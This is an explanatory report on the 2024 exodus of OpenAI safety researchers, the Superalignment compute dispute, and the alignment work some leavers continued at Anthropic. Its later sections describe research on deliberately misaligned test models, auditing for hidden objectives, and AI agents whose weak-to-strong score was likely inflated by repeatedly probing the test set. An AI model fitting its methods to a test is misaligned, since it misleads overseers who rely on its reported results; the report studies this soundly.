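# Where the Researchers Who Left OpenAI's Safety Teams in 2024 Went

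## OpenAI's long-term safety teams before the departures

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later set up a for-profit arm to raise money, and its board kept control of both. OpenAI also employed researchers who studied how AI far more powerful than existing systems might cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Many of them left during 2024, and the company dissolved two of their teams.

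An earlier group of OpenAI staff, including vice president of research Dario Amodei, had left to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, hired several of the people who left in 2024.

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed technical test. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI defines it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable tasks. This definition doesn't require a system to think as people do. Miles Brundage, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, called AGI an overloaded phrase in his essay *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. The phrase suggests a line that a system has either crossed or not, but in Brundage's view capability grows by degrees.

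Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, is further off than AGI. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that it might arrive within the decade and could disempower humanity or even cause human extinction. They focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they were unsure how fast the technology would advance and wanted to aim at the harder target.

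Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The standard technique in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones rated highly. This works only as well as the raters can judge. Someone can tell a polite email from a rude one, but would struggle to spot a hidden flaw in a huge program written by a far more skilled system. Sutskever and Leike concluded that existing alignment methods would not work for superintelligence.

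Long-term safety research differs from safety work on current products mainly because it studies systems that nobody has built yet. A team responsible for ChatGPT can watch what users do with it, find the harmful answers and correct them. OpenAI's list of problems with current models included misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. Researchers on long-term risk have to experiment on weaker systems and argue about how far the results will apply to future ones. The two kinds of work overlap in practice, since human feedback began as alignment research and became an ordinary part of making a chatbot usable. But Sutskever and Leike did distinguish between them, and described their new team's work as an addition to the safety work on current models.

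### The teams at the start of 2024

Three teams did most of the technical safety work. Aleksander Madry, who led the newest, Preparedness, divided the field by who does the harm in his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023). Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, Superalignment about bad AIs doing bad things to people, and Preparedness about bad people doing bad things with AI. The first and last categories sound nearly the same. Axios, in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), separated the teams more clearly by time: Safety Systems handled the tools already on sale, Preparedness the most powerful models still in development, and Superalignment future systems more capable than humans. A fourth group, under Brundage, worked on policy.

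OpenAI announced its **Superalignment** team on July 5, 2023, with Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, as joint leaders. Leike had joined OpenAI from Google's DeepMind in early 2021. Most of his OpenAI alignment team moved to Superalignment with him, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and others joined from elsewhere in the company.

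The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Its plan was to avoid aligning a superintelligence by hand. The researchers would first build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power and let it do much of the remaining work. Everything therefore depended on being able to trust that first automated researcher, and the plan had three parts meant to secure this:

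1. Train it with a signal that holds up on tasks people find hard to evaluate, by using AI systems to help judge other AI systems, and study how a model extends what it has learned to tasks nobody can supervise.
2. Check the result, by automating the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and see whether the checks catch them.

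In an early paper, published in December 2023, the team used a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for the human overseer and the stronger one for the future system, so the team could study the problem before any superintelligence existed. Axios reported that month that the team had roughly 15 to 20 people. Jeremy Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, put the number at about 25 in May 2024.

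**Policy Research, later AGI Readiness.** Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist, became head of policy research, and ended as senior adviser for AGI readiness. He distinguished OpenAI's ability to handle increasingly powerful systems from the world's ability to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI. He advised executives and the board on OpenAI's readiness. By his account, his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, and led work on its first several system cards, which describe a new model's risks and limits. They also published research on regulating advanced AI and controlling computing hardware. Rosie Campbell, a member of the readiness team, later testified that the team was particularly worried about a few companies holding a disproportionate share of AI capability, as The Mendocino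 Voice (2026) reported.

The name AGI Readiness probably dates from 2024. In December 2023 OpenAI still listed Policy Research, and no readiness team, among the groups that would contribute to its risk assessments. The team's size is harder to establish. Brundage wrote that he had managed dozens of people, but that was over more than six years, so it doesn't show how large the team was at any one time.

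In October 2023, OpenAI announced the **Preparedness** team, led by Madry, a machine learning professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Axios reported that December that the team had four people, including Madry, and planned to grow to the size of the other two teams.

The Preparedness team's job was to measure how dangerous each new model was, forecast how the danger would grow, and work out what precautions each level of danger called for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out the rules and defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. The team would grade each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. A model would score high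 in the second area, for example, if it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory university biology course, meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. The team reported to an internal advisory group drawn from across the company. The chief executive made the decisions, and the board could overrule them.

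**Safety Systems.** Lilian Weng led this team, which worked to make OpenAI's best models safe to release. OpenAI (2023), in an update for that year's AI safety summit in Britain, described the team's task as research and "systematic solutions" for safe deployment. Axios reported that it was about the same size as Superalignment. Its work was the most closely tied to OpenAI's products of the four groups, and most of that work falls outside long-term safety in the sense used here.

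Few people at OpenAI therefore worked on long-term risk. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Sharon Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety before the departures. That roughly matches the combined total of Superalignment's 15 to 25 people, the four in Preparedness and a handful of policy researchers.

### The board crisis of November 2023

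On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as its chairman. Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. Tasha McCauley, another director who voted for it, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman was telling it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers presented her testimony and Campbell's in his 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury decided in the company's favor. The staff rebelled against the firing, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in it, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and, according to Kahn's sources, never came back to work, although he remained an employee until May 2024. They said he no longer had access to Superalignment's work or a role in directing it, and that the team had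 lost the only member with enough standing in the company to win it computing power. Campbell testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Brundage, writing almost a year after the firing, called the most recent additions to the board steps in the right direction.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

Modern AI research runs on large numbers of specialized chips, and researchers inside a company compete for time on them. Experiments on the largest models, the best available stand-ins for future systems, need a lot of that time. When OpenAI launched Superalignment, it therefore publicly promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment.

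The wording didn't specify how to calculate the figure, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The base was also fixed at what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If that was 100 units, the 5% reading would give the team 5 units a year. If the company's annual supply later grew to 400 units, the team's share would be little more than 1%.

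Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed each quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but OpenAI's leadership routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Five said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, while another said it had existed from the start.

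These sources were anonymous and feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike partly supported their account under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", although he gave no numbers. It is less clear whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because on the reading that put most of the computing power in the final year, it still had three years to deliver. The refusals are the stronger evidence, because a company that meant to reach 20% had little reason to keep turning down a team so far below it, unless it planned to provide nearly all of the computing power late.

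OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and called for rigorous testing, "a very tight feedback loop", and more weight on models then in development than on theories about later ones. In July, five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether the company would honor the commitment and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024).

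On August 1, 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed, as it had said the previous July, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (post reproduced in Dataconomy, 2024). But the 2023 promise was for superintelligence alignment, which Sutskever and Leike had set apart from safety work on current models. They had also written that they expected many teams to contribute, which gives Altman's version some support. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count Safety Systems' work on ChatGPT toward the 20%. Altman did not say how much the Superalignment team, which no longer existed, had received.

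## Who left in 2024, and how many

William Saunders, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned on February 15, 2024, three months before the company dissolved the team. Others who studied long-term risk kept leaving until the end of the year. The table lists 20 of these people. Eighteen resigned, and OpenAI dismissed the other two for allegedly leaking information.

| Name | Work at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | How |
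|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment | February 15 | Resigned |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | By April 12 | Dismissed |
| Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning, earlier Superalignment | By April 12 | Dismissed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | April | Resigned |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Governance | Probably April | Resigned |
| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment (joint head) | May | Resigned |
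| Jan Leike | Superalignment (joint head) | May | Resigned |
| Jeffrey Wu | Superalignment | July | Resigned |
| Collin Burns | Superalignment | May to August | Resigned |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Superalignment | May to August | Resigned |
| Steven Bills | AGI safety | May to August | Resigned |
| Yuri Burda | AGI safety | May to August | Resigned |
| Todor Markov | AGI safety | May to August | Resigned |
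| Jonathan Uesato | AGI safety | May to August | Resigned |
| John Schulman | Research (a cofounder) | August | Resigned |
| Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness (head) | October 25 | Resigned |
| Lilian Weng | Safety Systems (head) | Late 2024 | Resigned |
| Richard Ngo | Safety or policy | Late 2024 | Resigned |
| Steven Adler | Safety or policy | Late 2024 | Resigned |
| Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness | Late 2024 | Resigned |

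Some of these dates are better sourced than others. Saunders gave his own in *William S's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as William S. The Information first reported the two dismissals, citing one person with knowledge of them. *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024) summarized that story on April 12, so both men had left by then. Gizmodo dates both Kokotajlo's and O'Keefe's resignations to April (*Daniel Kokotajlo*; *Cullen O’Keefe*), but its only source for O'Keefe's is his LinkedIn profile. Leike announced his resignation on Tuesday, May 14, immediately after Sutskever announced his, according to Fortune (2024).

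The July date for Wu comes from Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article about Brundage's resignation. In late August, Goldman named Burns, Kirchner, Bills, Burda, Markov and Uesato and wrote that they left after Sutskever and Leike, but didn't give a month for each. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024) reported Schulman's resignation on August 6. Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) reported that Brundage announced his resignation on a Wednesday in October and left that Friday. The dates for Weng, Ngo, Adler and Campbell are approximate.

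Four of the 20 are borderline cases. Izmailov was working on reasoning when OpenAI fired him, although he had spent time on the safety team. O'Keefe held legal and policy research roles, according to LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe*, so a list restricted to technical researchers would leave him out. SiliconANGLE credits Schulman with a key part in developing OpenAI's products, but Goldman counted him among the AGI safety staff. Weng's team worked mostly on products already in use. The list of 20 excludes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left in August over copyright. Meyer discussed both alongside Brundage, but neither worked on long-term safety.

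The list is probably also missing people. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Most had held jobs in AI safety, alignment or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Seven of them are in the table. The other five are Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry and Carroll Wainwright. NBC San Diego reported that the twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, so signing the request doesn't show that someone left in 2024. Some of the five may still belong on the list, so the count of 20 is best read as a minimum.

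### Kokotajlo's estimate

The best-known figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. About 14 had left, or 47%, which is the "nearly half" in Goldman's headline.

Kokotajlo based the estimate on what he knew personally. He had worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024 and still had friends there working on AGI safety, so he was well placed to make it. But he had been gone for four months, and Goldman's article doesn't list the 30 people or give a rule for whom to count.

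Goldman's article names ten people besides Kokotajlo who had left. Adding him, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and O'Keefe makes 15, close to the 14 that Kokotajlo's figures imply. The match is weaker if he didn't count Schulman, Izmailov or O'Keefe, because some of his 14 would then be people nobody has named.

The total of 30 is harder to check. The team sizes reported at the time, plus about five policy researchers, add up to between 24 and 34 people. Fourteen departures would be 41% to 58% of that, so the most precise estimate the evidence supports is that about half left.

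It is also unclear what the remaining 16 were doing. Kokotajlo said some former Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. He may have counted them as still working on AGI safety even though their team was gone. His figure excluded people working on the safety of OpenAI's existing models, so it doesn't mean that half of all safety staff had left.

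OpenAI did not comment before Goldman's article appeared. A day later, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson also called rigorous debate about AI's risks crucial, but did not confirm or dispute Kokotajlo's numbers, which OpenAI could have checked against its own staff records.

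The figure grew as other writers repeated it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* fairly rounded it to "about half" of the AGI safety researchers. Meyer, writing for Fortune two months after Goldman, put it at around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", which dropped the restriction to AGI. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* kept the right numbers but wrongly described the 30 people as the Superalignment team alone. Windows Central reported that more than half of the Superalignment team had left, and dated Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI to early 2023, more than a year too early. OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team in May, so it no longer existed by August.

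Obsolete identified the right group but got the share wrong when it wrote in October that Fortune had reported the loss of "more than half" of the employees focused on AGI safety. The error may have come from misreading the word "left". Goldman wrote that of about 30 staffers there were "only about 16 left", meaning that about 16 remained, but a hurried reader could think that 16 had departed, which would be 53%.

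"More than half" may have become true by the end of the year, although Kokotajlo never said it. If his 30 included Brundage, Ngo, Adler and Campbell, their departures would have raised the number who had left from 14 to 18, or 60% of the 30. This assumes that nobody else left, and it excludes anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime.

### Prominent leavers and a list fixed in advance

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that at least seven people who had worked on AGI safety had left OpenAI since the previous November. The Decoder identifies them as Sutskever, Leike, O'Keefe, Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had resigned, and Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, whom OpenAI had dismissed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* introduced a running list of "notable AI safety advocates" who had left.

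Lists like these favor prominent people because reporters are more likely to hear when they leave. A chief scientist's resignation is news the same day, but a researcher with no public following can leave without anyone outside the field noticing, unless they criticize the company or a former colleague mentions them. Goldman's article named Burns, Kirchner, Bills, Burda and Uesato but gave no details about any of them. Krueger, Sastry, Wainwright and Chowdhury were not on the 2024 lists and were named in a court filing the following spring.

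A list of leavers made from news reports will contain too many founders and team heads. They can raise money for a new company, or choose among offers, more easily than junior researchers can, so the list will probably exaggerate the number of people who started companies. It also leaves out everyone who stayed, so it can't show what proportion of a team left.

One way to avoid both problems is to start from a list made before the departures. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the Superalignment team's early experiments in using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half the gap between the weak model's performance and GPT-4's own best. The paper has twelve authors and describes the work as a joint project of the Superalignment Generalization team. They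 were listed because they did the research, so later fame or departure did not affect who was included.

At least seven of the twelve (58%) had left by the end of August 2024: Aschenbrenner, Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Leike, Sutskever and Wu. The other five are Bowen Baker, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar. Neither Vox nor Goldman reported that any of them had left, and none of them signed the 2025 court request. They may well have stayed, but all of these sources could have missed a quiet departure, so seven is a minimum.

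The 58% is higher than Kokotajlo's 47%, though with twelve people a single departure changes the result by eight percentage points. Excluding the two heads of Superalignment, five of ten had left. Counting only resignations, it was five of twelve, or 42%. The paper came from one part of one team and has no governance researchers among its authors. Even so, all three figures are fairly close to half, and they don't depend on Kokotajlo's memory or on his idea of who worked on AGI safety.

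AI researchers change jobs often, so some of these people would probably have left in any year. For a rough comparison, Obsolete looked at four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020. It found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company in October 2024, though it cautioned that it may have counted some people twice. That is a loss of roughly 30% a year over about five years. At that rate, two or three of the twelve Superalignment authors would have left by August 2024, but at least seven did. The older group's rate was already high, partly because the group includes people who left to found Anthropic.

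### The reasons they gave

Several of the leavers explained themselves in public:

- Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that he had "lost faith" in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself, in Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*.
- Kokotajlo wrote that he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI."
- O'Keefe said he was still pursuing safe and beneficial AGI, "but now in an independent role."
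- Sutskever made no complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", as Fortune (2024) reported.
- Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."
- Schulman wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and said he was not leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment research, according to Fortune (2025).
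- Brundage found OpenAI's limits on what he could publish too restrictive, and thought that people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from the industry.
- Adler regarded the AI laboratories' pursuit of AGI as a risky gamble with humanity's future, as Fortune (2025) reported that January.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, who disputes its stated reason. According to his account in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models, and sent it to members of the board after a major security incident. The company gave him a formal warning, then fired him months later for sharing another document with outside researchers. OpenAI said the document contained sensitive information, citing a line about planning for AGI by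 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had already published that timeline, and that it told him he was being fired instead of warned again because of the security memo. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. The Information could not establish what either he or Izmailov had allegedly leaked.

Saunders supported Leike's account of resources, testifying that Superalignment's leaders and "many key researchers" had resigned after struggling to get what they needed. This is consistent with the refused requests for computing power but hard to reconcile with Schulman's statement. The two accounts may describe different things, since Saunders and Leike were talking about one team's experience up to May, and Schulman about the company's support for alignment research in general. Schulman's statement does rule out attributing every departure to a shortage of resources.

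Brundage's complaint about publishing also has some support. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI had met a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage, whose criticism was milder, thought it reasonable for a company to put some limits on publication and had helped write OpenAI's rules.

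Since at least 2019, OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Obsolete credits Kokotajlo with bringing this to light in May 2024, by refusing to sign and telling a reporter at Vox. Anyone who left before then could have lost most of their OpenAI earnings by speaking freely, so a polite farewell or a lack of explanation is weak evidence of what they thought. Sutskever's warm statement came a few days before the policy became public. Schulman resigned more than two months afterward, so his words are harder to discount on these grounds.

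Some of those who left became more critical later. Wu told Vox in September 2024 that OpenAI's mission had been "reinterpreted to be fully aligned with profit." Markov, in a declaration filed with the 2025 court request, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the agreements. Markov worked by then for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose money if Musk won. Neither man gave these criticisms as his reason for resigning.

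The disagreements may go back to the board crisis of November 2023. Gizmodo examined a copy of the staff letter demanding Altman's return, which 702 of 770 employees had signed. About 9% of employees were missing from that copy, including five of the seven people on Vox's list: Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe. The final letter had 738 signatures, so some of the five may have signed later. Sutskever signed, although he had voted to fire Altman, and Brundage was among the first to sign.

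Goldman's article gives no individual reasons for Burns, Kirchner, Bills, Burda or Uesato. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned, but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He did not think they had acted together, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up."

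## The researchers who joined Anthropic

Jan Leike announced in the last week of May 2024 that he was joining Anthropic, about two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI. He wrote that he wanted "to continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024) and that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. He also used the announcement to recruit. According to Data Phoenix, he was to report to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Anthropic's existing scalable oversight researchers were expected to report to him. Leike later became joint head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

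At least five others on the list of 20 leavers worked at Anthropic at some point: Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov and John Schulman. Jonathan Uesato probably did too.

### Leike's research agenda

Scalable oversight means helping people judge work that is too long or too difficult for them to judge alone. A programmer who can't read a million lines of code might ask a model to point out likely faults, and then check only those. Leike had worked on this at OpenAI with William Saunders, Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills, in a 2022 paper about models that criticize their own answers to help human evaluators. The approach depends on work being easier to check than to do, and on people being able to tell good criticisms from bad ones.

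Weak-to-strong generalization is meant for that situation. It accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and tries to get a strong model to do better than the supervisor's labels. This sounds impossible, since a student that copies its teacher perfectly will copy the errors as well. But Burns and colleagues, in the Superalignment team's 2023 paper, argued that a large model may already know how to do the task, so that the teacher only has to draw the knowledge out. They measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

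(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Rewarding the student for confident predictions, even where it disagreed with the teacher, raised the share recovered on language tasks from about half to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies align chatbots. Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might be too easy, because future models will probably be very good at imitating human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may not have been especially good at imitating a small model's.

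OpenAI's 2023 plan centered on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the alignment research themselves. The other two lines of research support this one, because people have to judge whether an automated researcher's results are right, even when the work is beyond their own expertise. Leike's agenda at Anthropic was essentially the one he had drawn up at OpenAI.

### Who followed, and how good the evidence is

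| Name | Joined Anthropic? | Latest dated evidence of working there |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Yes, May 2024 | April 2026 |
| John Schulman | Yes, August 2024 | Left by February 2025 |
| Pavel Izmailov | Yes, probably mid-2024 | Spring 2026, alongside a university post |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Yes, date unclear | August 2026 |
| Collin Burns | Yes, by June 2025 | June 2025; left by April 2026 |
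| Todor Markov | Yes, by April 2025 | April 2025 |
| Jonathan Uesato | Probably | 2025 |
| Jeffrey Wu | Unconfirmed | None |
| Steven Bills | Unconfirmed | None |
| Yuri Burda | Unconfirmed | None |

Schulman's move is the best documented after Leike's. He announced it himself (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*) and soon moved on to Mira Murati's startup (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*).

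Izmailov's employment profile on The Org, *Pavel Izmailov*, lists May 2024 as his starting date at Anthropic, the same month as Leike's. The month is only approximate, because the profile also lists him at OpenAI until May, although OpenAI had dismissed him by April 12. His speaker biography in *Keynote 6* (2025), from the machine learning conference ICLR, describes him as an Anthropic researcher who contributed to Claude 3.7. He became an assistant professor at New York University in fall 2025, and his web page, *Pavel Izmailov*, still described him as an Anthropic researcher when he was teaching there in spring 2026. The page also credits him with work on Claude 4 and lists reinforcement learning and reasoning before alignment among his interests. At least part of his job at Anthropic was therefore making its models more capable, and counting him as a safety researcher who changed employers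 would overstate what is known.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic as Burns's employer in June 2025. He had left by April 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), which reported on a government post he had been about to take. Kirchner's most recent paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), places him at Anthropic in August 2026. Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* also credits him with work on auditing models for hidden objectives, which is close to the Superalignment plan's tests on deliberately misaligned models. None of these sources establishes the month when either man joined Anthropic.

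Goldman described Markov as a researcher at Anthropic in April 2025, when he joined the court request in Musk's lawsuit, but didn't say what he worked on.

Uesato's move is inferred from his publications. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Jonathan Uesato*, lists two 2025 papers written with Leike and many others, one of them also with Kaplan and Schulman. Sharing a paper with Anthropic staff doesn't prove that someone works there. Burns's 2025 paper has fifteen authors, five of whom worked elsewhere, at universities, a foundation and other organizations. But employment at Anthropic is the most likely explanation for two papers in a year with its alignment leadership.

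There is less evidence about the other three. dblp's *Jeff Wu 0003* still lists OpenAI as Wu's affiliation, which has been out of date since July 2024, and Goldman didn't name his employer when he signed the court request. Goldman also didn't say in August 2024 where Bills or Burda had gone. Both had written papers with Leike at OpenAI (ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan*, for example, lists Burda as an author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*), but that doesn't show where they went next.

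Seven of the researchers who wrote "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) are known to have left OpenAI by August 2024. Four of them went to Anthropic: Leike, Burns, Izmailov and Kirchner.

Leike's presence at Anthropic probably helped most to attract people who wanted to continue the same research. He arrived early, said what he would work on and invited applications, and former colleagues then appeared as his co-authors. He is the last author, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher, on both Burns's 2025 paper and one that Kirchner helped write in 2026. But Izmailov had lost his job at OpenAI before Leike resigned, and Schulman said publicly that he wanted to do technical alignment work. Anthropic had also competed for such people before. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, some of the twelve former employees in the court request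 had turned down offers from Anthropic or Google because they trusted OpenAI's nonprofit oversight. Once that trust was gone, Anthropic would have been an obvious alternative even without Leike.

Kirchner was still at Anthropic in August 2026 and Leike in April, and both were probably there at the end of the year. Izmailov may have been there part-time. The evidence for Markov and Uesato is too old to show whether they were still there.

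### What they worked on

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 show former Superalignment researchers continuing the OpenAI work at Anthropic.

In a June 2025 paper, Wen and colleagues, including Burns and Leike, asked whether a model could learn a task from labels it had written itself. Unlike the 2023 experiments, their method used no supervisor, and they described it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization.

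Suppose a model has to decide which of 2,560 claims are true. The method, called Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of labels that best hangs together according to the model, and researchers then train the model on those labels. The score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

Here P(D) measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. α sets the weight of P(D) relative to I(D). Predictability alone wouldn't be enough, because labeling every claim true would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

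Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score. To help it escape a bad start, it also sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on.

On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained this way was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% after training on correct labels. On checking mathematical solutions, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. The method reached 68.0% on picking the more helpful and harmless of two answers, which is judged by human opinion because there is no answer key. Training on ordinary human labels reached 65.5%. Wen and colleagues wrote that they were at first very skeptical of results this good. They reran the experiments with the correct labels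 removed from the files, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers built one reward model from human labels and one from labels Claude generated, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants did equally well on average, though the one trained using Claude's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. However, another Anthropic reward model graded the assistants, so this was more a measure of agreement between AI systems than a test against human judgment.

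The most informative test may be one that the method failed. The researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. It can bring out only concepts that the model already has. This is a serious limit for alignment, since a model whose idea of "harmless" differed from its developers' would learn its own version more firmly. Wen and colleagues accepted that people would still have to write the principles and check how the model interprets them.

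**Giving the problem to AI agents.** Ten months later, Kirchner and Leike co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.), in which nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the 2023 problem. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, run experiments and share findings with the others. Their task was to recover as much as possible of the performance gap between a weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a stronger student with 4 billion. The main test was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which the original methods had done badly.

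Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or only $22 an hour. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked about 112 hours in total, so the agents had far more time.

The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance. They could submit predictions for the test questions without limit and see the score each time, so their methods could be fitted to the test. Results on tasks the agents hadn't worked on are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in math and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in math but made coding worse.

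A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, produced an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary described the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the full account it had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had applied the method poorly and that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents start with.

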